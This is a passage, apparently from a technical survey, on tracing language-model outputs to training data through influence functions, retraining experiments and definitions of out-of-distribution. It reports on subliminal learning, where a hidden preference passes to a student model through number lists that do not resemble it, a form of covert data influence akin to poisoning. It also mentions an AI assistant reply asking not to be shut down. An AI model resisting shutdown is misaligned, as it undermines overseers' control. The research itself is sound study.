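The correlations with retraining from scratch are all close to zero, though they are rough because they are based on twenty deletions. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, which is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopted the PBRF as its target. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the formula's unrealistic assumptions.

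Substituting the PBRF for retraining is more of a problem for claims about novelty. Whether a model could have produced an output without a certain document is a question about a model that never trained on it. The PBRF starts from a model that did, and its penalty for changed predictions protects whatever the document taught the model about the rest of the training data.

### Randomness and exact influence

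Retraining is a noisy standard because two training runs on the same data usually start from different random parameters and process the data in a different order, so they produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no attribution method can predict this variation from the data.

The effect of removing a single document may be far smaller than the noise between training runs. For example, if the loss on a query had a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, and removing a document raised the loss by 0.001 on average, it would take about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference in mean loss to the size of the effect.

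Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that they are studying one particular model. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each training example's weight would have changed the final model. This approach is called unrolling, and earlier versions of it, such as SOURCE, only approximate the calculation.

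To test MAGIC, researchers dropped random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Much of the usual error therefore comes from approximating influence, not from the idea of influence. But accuracy declined as more data was removed, and MAGIC works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects on the model, which is not true of many standard training procedures.

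MAGIC also requires a lot of computation, three to five times as much per query as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for large numbers of queries. One backward pass can measure the influences on a weighted combination of several queries, and their methods, MAGE and SPELL, estimate the influences on every query from fewer passes than there are queries. They tested the methods on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. Neither paper traces an output through the pretraining of a large language model.

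### When either of two documents is enough

Even a perfect measurement of the leave-one-out effect can miss a dependence. Suppose two documents state the same obscure fact, and training on either one is enough to learn it. A model trained on both gives the right answer with a probability of 95%. If either document is left out, the probability is still 95% because the other remains, so each has an effect of zero. If both are left out, the probability falls to 5%, which shows that the answer depends on the pair even though neither document has an effect by itself.

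Shapley values, a method from game theory, handle this case better. They average a document's effect over all possible orders of adding the documents to the training set. In half the orders, A comes before B and adds 90 percentage points, and in the other half it adds nothing, so each document gets credit for 45 points. However, computing these values requires retraining the model on many different subsets. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) say in *Concept Influence* that such methods take a prohibitive amount of compute even for small models.

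A low leave-one-out effect doesn't rule out verbatim copying, because other copies of the removed example may remain in the training data. The more copies there are, the less effect removing one has. For example, a model that recites the Apache License is plainly reproducing training data, but the license is so widely copied that removing any one copy would make almost no difference.

Repetition is common even outside web crawls. Sindlinger and colleagues sampled 341 million sentences from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Duplicates remain a significant problem for attribution, so they deleted exact repeats, which left only 163 million sentences. Their method would not have removed sentences that differ by a single word.

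The influence formula can also give low scores to text that a model knows well. As the model gets better at predicting a document, the gradient of its loss on that document tends to shrink, and the score shrinks with it. Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length so that a few items with very large gradients do not dominate the results. This also keeps well-learned text from scoring low just because its gradients are small, but the score no longer estimates the size of the leave-one-out effect.

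Removing all similar items together largely solves the redundancy problem. Liu and colleagues did this before retraining by deleting every passage that shared a run of tokens with their target sequences.

### How far influence and resemblance agree

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared influence with BM25, the keyword-matching score. The researchers had six small language models complete 100 short prompts, such as "To open the locked door, you'll need". For each prompt and its completion, they ranked 100,000 documents by BM25 and by influence, estimated with EK-FAC. The documents were a random sample from a public pretraining corpus, each cut to its first 300 tokens.

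For OLMo2-1B, the EK-FAC influence ranking and the BM25 ranking shared an average of 11% of their top 100 documents. Two unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%, so the overlap is far above chance, but on average 89 of the 100 most influential documents were not in the BM25 top 100. With gradient similarity instead of EK-FAC, the overlap was only 1%.

The agreement was also lopsided. Of the top 100 documents by BM25, 34% were among the top 1,000 by influence, while 28% of the top 100 by influence were among the top 1,000 by BM25. When the cutoff was widened from 1,000 to 20,000, the gap grew, with shares of about 80% and 65%. So documents that share words with the output tend to have some influence, but many influential documents share few words with it.

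The common shortcut of computing influence only for candidates found by a fast keyword search would discard many documents with high influence scores. Anders and colleagues mixed the top 100 documents from one method's ranking with 100 random ones and checked whether the other method scored the top documents higher. Influence scored a document from the BM25 keyword ranking above a random one 83% of the time, but BM25 scored an influential document above a random one only 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

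None of this shows which ranking is right, because Anders and colleagues did not retrain any models to check. BM25 was sometimes clearly wrong. One of its top three documents for the locked door was about Scrum, a way of managing software projects, and influence ranked that document 9,772nd. But influence scores also have problems. The ranking ignores their sign, so the most influential documents can include some that made the output less likely. The formula also gives a score to any text, whether or not the model trained on it, and outsiders can't confirm that Llama or Qwen, two of the six models, trained on these documents.

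### Testing influence by removing data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods by retraining models. They chose a property they could identify in the training data, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that had the property. They then looked for test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second got wrong. The deleted sentences should account for the difference, so a good influence method should rank them near the top for those questions.

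Each test question pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Questions about facts have several incorrect sentences, which give other answers. The researchers subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one, which cancels much of what the two have in common. The table shows results for their largest models, which trained on about 5 billion tokens. "Lost" questions are those only the full model got right, and "gained" questions are those only the filtered model got right. The last column gives the share of the top 10 training sentences that had the property, using the best influence method for each case.

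| Property removed | Lost | Gained | Top 10 with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| Words that usually need a negation ("anymore") | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus model | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia model | 261 | 158 | 26% |

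The sentences about any one fact are a tiny part of the data, so even 26% is far better than chance. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. Gradient similarity was usually the weakest, though on word order in questions it reached 37%, compared with 15% for TrackStar. But if only a quarter to a third of the sentences an influence method ranks highest are relevant, the method is a poor basis for saying which documents a fact came from.

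The test itself may account for part of the low recovery. If retraining changed answers only at random, the model would lose about as many facts as it gained. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts but also gained 158, so many of the losses may be unrelated to the deleted sentences, and no method could trace those. Recovery was highest for the two properties with almost no gains and lowest for those with many. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of the gains to the deletions themselves. For example, deleting sentences about Warsaw can stop the model from naming it as the Czech capital, so that it answers Prague instead. They trained only one pair of models for each setting, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

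The filters were also imperfect. On a sample the researchers labelled by hand, the filter for word order in questions found 62% of the relevant sentences, and 62% of the sentences it removed were relevant. Some sentences may therefore have been wrongly counted as hits or misses.

For the Wikipedia model, Sindlinger and colleagues also examined which sentences K-FAC ranked in the top 10 for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France. Only 19% mentioned both Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one of the two. In another check, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame the scaling of gradients, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. For grammar, most of the retrieved sentences that lacked the exact construction contained a related one.

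The filtered model also shows that a matching sentence in the corpus need not be the reason for an answer. The full Wikipedia model answered 659 of the test facts correctly, and a search of the full corpus would have found apparent sources for all of them. The filtered model still answered 398 of these correctly, although the researchers had deleted every sentence in which they could find both names, as well as sentences with only one of the names if that name was not too common. Either the filter missed other wordings of these facts, or the model could work out the answers from different evidence.

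### Keyword search is better at finding facts

Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which BM25 beat influence methods at finding the documents that state a fact. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not already know, and BM25 found the relevant training examples better than a gradient-based method or an embedding search did. In 2025, Chang and colleagues found that BM25 also beat their own method, TrackStar, on pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

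In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, influence beat BM25 on facts, but mainly because the test subtracted the score for a false sentence from the score for the true one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other removes "Paris" from the search and leaves only "France", which occurs in many irrelevant sentences. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone, and someone tracing a real output would normally have only one sentence.

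BM25 can beat influence functions at finding documents that state a fact even if the influence scores are correct, because a document can state a fact without having changed the model. If 50 documents state it, each should have little influence, and a perfect influence method would rank them low. Keyword search is still better for finding near-duplicates, and it takes less compute. Influence functions are useful for judging whether those matches affected the output.

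Influence scores may depend more on surface resemblance than this division suggests. Kowal and colleagues argue that tracing a single output tends to favour training examples with similar wording or syntax, even when the aim is to explain a broader behaviour such as flattery. They instead measure influence on a direction in the model's internal activations that represents the behaviour. In tests on data that makes models behave badly, removing the top-ranked examples worked better with this method than with ordinary influence functions.

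### When only a sample was scored

Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to score 100,000 documents for one prompt. They estimate that scoring a billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take about 20 days on 1,024 newer GPUs. Researchers therefore usually score only a sample of the training data, which severely limits what they can conclude when they find no near-duplicate among the most influential items.

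OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a larger relative of the OLMo model in this experiment, trained on 3.2 billion documents. If the smaller model's training set is about as large, a sample of 100,000 contains one document in 32,000. If an output was copied from a single document, the sample has a 0.003% chance of containing that document. By the formula for updating on an empty search, finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds of "not copied" by at most 1.00003, which leaves a belief of 50% practically unchanged. Cutting the documents to 300 tokens weakens the search further, since the relevant passage may come later.

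Redundancy is a problem for larger samples. Sindlinger and colleagues scored 5 million of 146 million training sentences, or 3.4%, in their grammar tests. A sample of that size would probably miss a source that occurs only once. If the training data had 20 near-copies of the source, the sample would contain at least one of them about half the time. But with 19 others left, removing that one copy would change little, so its score would be lower and it might well not rank among the most influential items.

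Estimating the curvature from a sample of the data can also distort the influence scores themselves. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024) report in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* that small random subsets give inconsistent estimates, at least for an image classifier. In their tests, more representative subsets helped, and random subsets did about as well once they were large enough.

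When a study finds no near-duplicate among the most influential items, the training data may contain none, or it may contain one that made no difference. The study may also have missed a near-duplicate because it was outside the sample, because other copies meant that removing it alone would change little, or because the approximation scored it too low. A better procedure is to search the whole corpus for near-duplicates first, then score any that are found alongside a random sample for comparison. A high score would suggest that the output depends on them, but ruling out dependence after a low score would require removing the whole group and retraining the model.

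## Learning from evidence that looks nothing like the test

Researchers who study grammar have tested the third premise, that an output without a close match does not depend on particular training items, by removing items from the training data and retraining models. Grammar suits this method because a program can find almost every instance of a construction in a corpus, which is much harder to do for an idea or a method of proof.

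In filtered-corpus training, researchers delete every instance of a pattern from the training data and train a new model on what is left, as Sindlinger and colleagues did to check influence functions. If the new model still handles the pattern, it probably learned it from indirect evidence, meaning training items that help a model learn a pattern without containing an instance of it.

### A construction the model never saw

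In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days". The usual order is "five beautiful days", and the rarer version is odd because it puts the singular article "a" before a plural noun. They trained small language models on BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words, about as much language as a person might plausibly learn from. The construction appears 2,448 times in the corpus, in about 0.02% of utterances.

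The test consisted of 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each came with four broken versions. One swapped the adjective and the number, and the other three each left out the article, the adjective or the number. A model got a phrase right only if it scored the intact version above all four broken ones. The score adjusted for how common the individual words were.

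Models trained on the full corpus were right 70% of the time, and models trained without the construction were right 47% of the time, still far above chance. A model that ranked the five versions of a phrase at random would put the intact one first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin tosses, which is too low because all four comparisons involve the same intact phrase. Simple models that only count runs of two or four words scored 0%, so familiar word sequences can't explain the result.

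Another possible explanation is that the filter missed some instances. In a sample checked by hand, it had found 17 out of 18. To test how much a few hundred missed instances could matter, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the real phrases with scrambled versions, such as "ninety whopping a pages". This hardly changed how well the models did on either order. When they replaced all the real phrases with scrambled ones, the models scored about 43% on the real order and 37% on the scrambled order, even though they had seen only the scrambled order. Something in the rest of the corpus must therefore favour the real construction.

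To find out what, they removed other kinds of sentence along with the construction and filled the gap with more of the remaining text. Two removals did the most damage:

- About 63,000 utterances treat an amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time".
- In ordinary English, "a" comes before an adjective about 15 times as often as before a number. Misra and Mahowald removed enough text to make the two equally common.

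Removing the same amount of text at random did less harm. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect, although they share the target's unusual word order and a search for similar phrases would probably rank them first. The models' judgments of "a beautiful five days" thus depended on sentences that researchers could identify, but mostly on ones that such a search would have missed.

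### When indirect evidence fails

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, worked in the opposite direction and added evidence instead of removing it. They invented words, inserted sentences containing them into 16 million words of Wikipedia, and trained a small model on the result. They then tested whether the model preferred, for example, "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". The inserted sentences came in three kinds:

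| Evidence | Example | Result after up to 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "wug has devoted herself" | Accuracy generally rose on all seven phenomena |
| Same structure, other words | "wug is painting herself" | Accuracy rose on about half of them |
| Different structure and words | "wug judges her work" | Accuracy rarely rose |

In one case, indirect evidence made the model worse. In the sentence "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", "what" is the object of "wug", so the sentence shows that "wug" takes an object. But no object comes after "wug", and the model apparently learned that none should come after it. The more such sentences it saw, the more often it rejected "some trees wugged the car".

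These results are compatible with those of Misra and Mahowald because the tasks are different. Misra and Mahowald's models had to accept a new arrangement of words they knew well, and evidence about word arrangements appears throughout the corpus. Oba and colleagues' model had to learn a property of one new word, such as its gender, and only the inserted sentences contained that word. The invented words also lacked the usual endings. When Oba and colleagues let plural forms end in "s", accuracy on matching "this" or "these" to the noun rose from 47% to 80.5% with no inserted sentences. The model had learned the plural ending from other words, which served as indirect evidence about the new one.

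More text does not always help either. Sindlinger and colleagues trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than the other grammar studies. In their two largest settings, removing the direct instances reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four constructions. For words that usually need a negation, such as "anymore", accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team chose constructions that seemed likely to depend on specific examples, so these may be harder than average to learn indirectly. Each pattern therefore has to be tested to find out whether a model can learn it without direct instances.

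### Finding the evidence without guessing

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might matter before they could test them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find candidates instead. They took 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. Patil and colleagues (2024) had removed the direct instances of each phenomenon from the corpus and found that accuracy generally fell only modestly, so the corpus had to contain other evidence.

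The experiment had four steps:

1. Train five reference models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models have 67 million parameters each and differ only in their random starting values.
2. For each phenomenon, score every training sentence by how much it supports the model's preference for the grammatical sentence in a set of test pairs.
3. Discard the sentences that a filter identifies as direct instances, and take the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.
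4. Remove those 60,000, retrain from the same starting values with the data in the same order, and test on pairs that played no part in the scoring.

Influence functions need a smooth quantity, and accuracy is not smooth, because a pair is either right or wrong. Dai and colleagues therefore used

loss on a pair = −log σ(m), where m = log p(grammatical) − log p(ungrammatical)

Here p is the probability that the model gives a sentence, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin m into a number between 0 and 1. Each pair has weight σ(−m) in the influence scores. If the model gives both sentences the same probability, m is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If it gives the grammatical one 20 times the probability of the other, m is about 3 and the weight is about 0.05. The scores therefore favour training sentences that support the model's weaker preferences.

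For comparison, Dai and colleagues removed three other groups of 60,000 sentences. The first was a random sample matched to the influential sentences in length and word frequency. The second contained the best keyword matches to the test pairs, by BM25 score. The third was a random sample of direct instances, which only five phenomena had enough of. The table shows accuracy in percent for those five and for two of the phenomena that depended most on the influential sentences. Guessing would give 50%.

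| Example of a correct test sentence | Nothing removed | Random | Keyword matches | Direct instances | Influential, not direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | – | 6.3 |
| "Only Bill would ever complain" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | – | 42.0 |
| "No man has revealed more than 5 forks" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
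| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina" | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| "The woman cleans every public park" | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |

Removing the influential sentences did more harm than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that a keyword search would return as the closest matches usually made little difference.

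The comparison with direct instances is less fair because Dai and colleagues picked the influential sentences by score but the direct instances at random. For some phenomena, most of the direct instances also stayed in the corpus. By their ranking, direct instances are more influential than average. For example, sentences with "there is" or "there are" and a quantifier make up 1.2% of the corpus, but 15% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for that phenomenon and 90% of the top 100. Even so, direct instances never made up more than about a third of the top 60,000 for any phenomenon, and the median share was 5.7%.

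### What the influential sentences have in common

The influential sentences shared few words with the test pairs. Their average BM25 score was only 15% to 33% higher than that of the random sentences. They shared more structure with the pairs, which Dai and colleagues measured by how many of the filter's structural conditions a sentence met. In the 11 phenomena where this measure could vary, the influential sentences met these conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of the random sentences, with a median of 4.7.

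In one test pair, "a lot of patients who can sell some couch" investigated either "themselves" or "itself". "Themselves" is correct because the pronoun refers to the patients, although "couch" is closer. An influential training sentence for this phenomenon is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It is about television presenters and has no relative clause, but like the test sentence, it has a reflexive pronoun that agrees with the subject and another noun that the pronoun does not refer to. An embedding search would be unlikely to connect the two sentences.

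Some of the influential sentences are not really indirect evidence, because for three phenomena the filters removed a construction only if it contained words from the benchmark's lists. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counts as indirect evidence for matching "those" to a plural noun because "products" is not on the list, though most people would call it a direct instance. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so nobody knows how many other direct instances the filters missed. For these phenomena, the experiment partly shows that models learn from the same construction with different words.

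The largest losses are weaker evidence of dependence than the smaller losses on well-learned constructions, such as the 10-point loss on "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". Accuracy on "It's herself who Karen criticized" fell to 6.3%, whereas a model that had simply lost its knowledge of the construction would score about 50%. The retrained models therefore almost always preferred the ungrammatical sentence. Removing the sentences that pushed hardest towards the right answer had left a corpus tilted towards the wrong one. The models had also barely learned this construction before the removal. In such cases, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, removal may only shift preferences about the templates used to generate the test pairs.

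### Procedures instead of answers

The models in these grammar experiments are tiny by current standards. In much larger models, influence functions have also found sources that share few words with the output, though these findings were not confirmed by retraining. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compared models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters on a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For the smaller model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were about subjects like Israeli coalition politics. For the larger model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

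In the same work, influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorizing a few of them. But a training passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. In the opposite order, its influence was close to zero. These findings are based on approximate estimates of influence for a fraction of the training data, and the larger model is now several generations old.

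In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to compare factual questions with reasoning questions. They scored the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics questions that required reasoning. These involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

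| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

An answer to a reasoning question also counted if its steps appeared in separate documents. A search of part of the sample found the answer to at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500, so the low figures don't simply mean that the answers were missing from the sample.

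The influential documents for the reasoning questions often explained or applied a method. The slope of a line through (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), so the line through (2, 3) and (6, 11) has a slope of 8/4 = 2. Documents giving this formula in mathematical notation or code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. Code was over-represented among the influential documents, and documents from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were about ten times as common there as in the training data.

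A document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to strongly influence the answers to others with different numbers. The questions' similar wording could have explained this, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked alike but required no reasoning, and mostly found no such correlation. For factual questions, each answer depended on a largely separate set of documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from documents rather than by retrieving answers.

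If they are right, a slope question with numbers nobody has used before has no match in the training data, but the model's answer still depends on documents that teach the formula. A search for "slope of a line" would find those documents, while a search for the question or its answer would not.

The 5 million documents are only a sample, and Ruis and colleagues concede that the models could be relying on documents so rare that the sample missed them. They consider this unlikely for sums with small numbers, because the influential documents they found were relevant and the answers in the sample scored low for influence. The study also leaves out the fine-tuning data, treats part of each network as fixed, and covers only simple problems that the models could usually solve.

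Low influence could also result from repetition, because removing one of many copies changes little. "7 − 4 = 3" must occur in a huge number of documents, while a niche fact, such as the year a particular library opened, may occur in only a few. Part of the contrast between facts and arithmetic could therefore reflect how common the answers are. But repetition can't explain everything, because the slope formula is common too and documents containing it still ranked high.

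### A preference hidden in numbers

The influential documents in these studies had something recognisable in common with the output, even if it was only a structure or a method. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data has nothing recognisable in common with the behaviour it produces. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then filtered its output so that only numbers remained, and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before. The effect requires the student and the teacher to start from the same base model or a very similar one, so an unrelated model would not learn the preference from the same numbers.

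Searching the fine-tuning data for references to cats, by keyword or by meaning, would find nothing. Yet the student's new preference must come from that data, since the student did not have it before fine-tuning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The researchers trained a student based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The share was 50% after fine-tuning at rank 32, but only 10% at rank 512. In their tests with animals, the effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights.

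The transfer also depended on context. In training, the numbers had followed a standard opening instruction, which began "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" and continued with a line about being helpful. When Nief and colleagues left the instruction out of the test, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 13% of its answers. For students that had learned to prefer cats or eagles, switching off the add-on at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

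Their title claims more than their evidence supports, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Because subliminal learning is fragile, it is also an unlikely explanation for most surprising outputs. But one clear case is enough to show that an output can depend on particular data that does not resemble it, even in meaning.

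### Telling the two apart

If a similarity search finds no near-duplicates, the output may still depend on a small set of documents that the search missed, as the student's preference for wolves does. The model may also have learned a general procedure from many documents, as Ruis and colleagues believe happened with slopes. These possibilities overlap, because a model has to learn a procedure from some data. They differ in how much else the model learned from the same data, which researchers can measure by removing that data and retraining.

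Removing training documents can show what a model relies on to find the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (6, 11). If removing a few documents makes the model fail on this question but not on the same question with other numbers, it was relying on something specific to those points. If removing the documents that teach the formula makes it fail on all slope questions but not on other arithmetic, it had learned a procedure from them. If neither removal has any effect, either the model learned from other documents or the remaining data contains enough of the same evidence.

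Dai and colleagues found that removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those of another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3. The sentences' benefit was therefore mostly specific to their own phenomenon, but some phenomena shared evidence. Matching "this" or "these" to a noun is nearly the same task whether or not an adjective comes between them, and removing the evidence for either version lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points. The models seem to have learned something that covers both.

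Such tests take a lot of compute. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with different sentences removed, which used most of the project's roughly 5,700 GPU-hours, even though each model had only 67 million parameters. Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from fine-tuning data and confirmed that accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones, but they did not repeat the pretraining of their 7- and 35-billion-parameter models without the slope documents. Their conclusion about procedures is therefore still based on influence scores.

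## New items and new distributions

An output may be missing from the training data by chance, because a corpus is only a sample of what its sources could have produced, or because the sources would never have produced anything like it. A search that finds nothing is consistent with both explanations, but the fifth premise, that the output lies outside the training distribution, is true only in the second case.

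Let P be the probability distribution that the training items are drawn from, and Q the one that the test items are drawn from. A test is in-distribution if Q equals P and out-of-distribution if it does not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets up the problem this way. The definition does not depend on whether any test items are near-duplicates of training items.

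### Adding five-digit numbers

There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, from 10,000 to 99,999, so there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of them. Suppose we train a model to add by showing it one million random pairs with their sums, then test it on more random pairs.

The training set holds one in every 8,100 possible pairs, so a test pair is almost never in it. A near-duplicate of a test pair differs from it by one digit. The first digit of each number can change to 8 other values, since it can't be 0, and each of the remaining four can change to 9. That makes 8 + 4 × 9 = 44 changes per number, or 88 near-duplicates per pair. On average, the training set contains 88/8,100, or about 0.011, near-duplicates per test pair, so only about 1% of test pairs have one there. All the test pairs are still in-distribution, because we drew them the same way as the training pairs.

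The figure depends heavily on what counts as near. About 36% of test pairs have a training pair within two digits, and practically all have one within three. A search for training pairs with the same sum would usually succeed, since a test pair has about seven of them on average.

A model that gets nearly all the test pairs right has certainly generalized, because copying the sum of the nearest training pair would almost always give a wrong answer. But the test covers only five-digit numbers, and the model could still fail on every pair of six-digit numbers. Such pairs are a shift in length and have probability zero under P.

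A distribution can shift even if P could produce every test item. About 5% of five-digit pairs need a carry in every column, as in 58,967 + 64,385. If we tested the model only on those pairs, each one could have appeared in training, but Q would differ from P and the error rate might be much higher.

A model's errors on new items therefore have two sources:

error on Q − error on the training items = (error on P − error on the training items) + (error on Q − error on P)

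Suppose the model gets none of its training pairs wrong, 1% of fresh five-digit pairs wrong and 60% of six-digit pairs wrong. The first bracket, the gap between training pairs and fresh five-digit pairs, is then 1 percentage point, and the second, the gap between fresh five-digit pairs and six-digit pairs, is 59. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that classical theory deals with the first bracket. The second can be any size unless we assume some relation between P and Q.

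### Competing definitions

We know P for the sums because we chose it, but nobody knows P for a web corpus, and a single output doesn't determine a Q. People who call one output out-of-distribution must therefore mean something else, and they could mean at least four things.

The output might be outside the support of P, which is the set of items that P can produce. Six-digit pairs are outside it. But people can type almost anything, so hardly any paragraph is outside the support of web text. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that language models can't generate scientific data beyond their training distribution. It uses the empirical distribution instead, which gives probability only to items in the training data. Unless some rule extends it to nearby points, the support of this distribution excludes every unseen item, including 99.99% of fresh five-digit pairs. "No match found" and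 "out-of-distribution" then mean the same thing by definition, so the fifth premise is trivially true.

Another candidate is the convex hull of the training items, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. It consists of every weighted average of the items, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Prediction is interpolation inside the hull and extrapolation outside it.

The output might also belong to a new domain. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) defines a domain as a group of images with a common style, such as sketches or paintings. The researcher decides where one domain ends and another begins. For example, six-digit addition is a new domain if domains are defined by the number of digits, but not if all addition counts as one domain.

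Finally, the output might combine known parts in a new way. Kempf and colleagues say a model generalizes compositionally if it can classify new combinations of classes and styles that it has seen only separately, such as a sketch of a dog after photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. The patch mosaics that image generators produce are also new combinations. So is almost any unseen pair of five-digit numbers, since each number appears about 22 times in the training set.

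A new combination is out-of-distribution only if something systematically keeps it out of the training data. Suppose we delete every pair with a 7 above an 8 in the units column, about 1% of all pairs, and train on the rest. The model still sees 7s and 8s in that column, and 7 above 8 in other columns. A test on the deleted pairs is out-of-distribution, even though each has 18 near-duplicates in the training data that differ from it only in the 7 or only in the 8. So a lack of near-duplicates is neither sufficient nor necessary for a test to be out-of-distribution.

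### The convex hull in high dimensions

The convex hull definition doesn't work for images or text, though it looks like the most objective of these definitions because a computer can check it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows why, citing a theorem about N random points in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point from the same ball almost certainly falls inside the hull of the others if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is below it. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value.

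Even if real images vary in fewer ways than they have pixels, fewer points are needed only when the images lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension. A curve has one dimension, but if it bends through 100 dimensions, the number of points needed still grows exponentially with those 100.

Balestriero and colleagues also ran ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, through a trained network that describes each image by 512 numbers, and tested whether new images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 of the 512 numbers, 90% did. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. The share cannot be higher with all 512, because a point inside the hull on all 512 numbers is also inside it on any selection of them.

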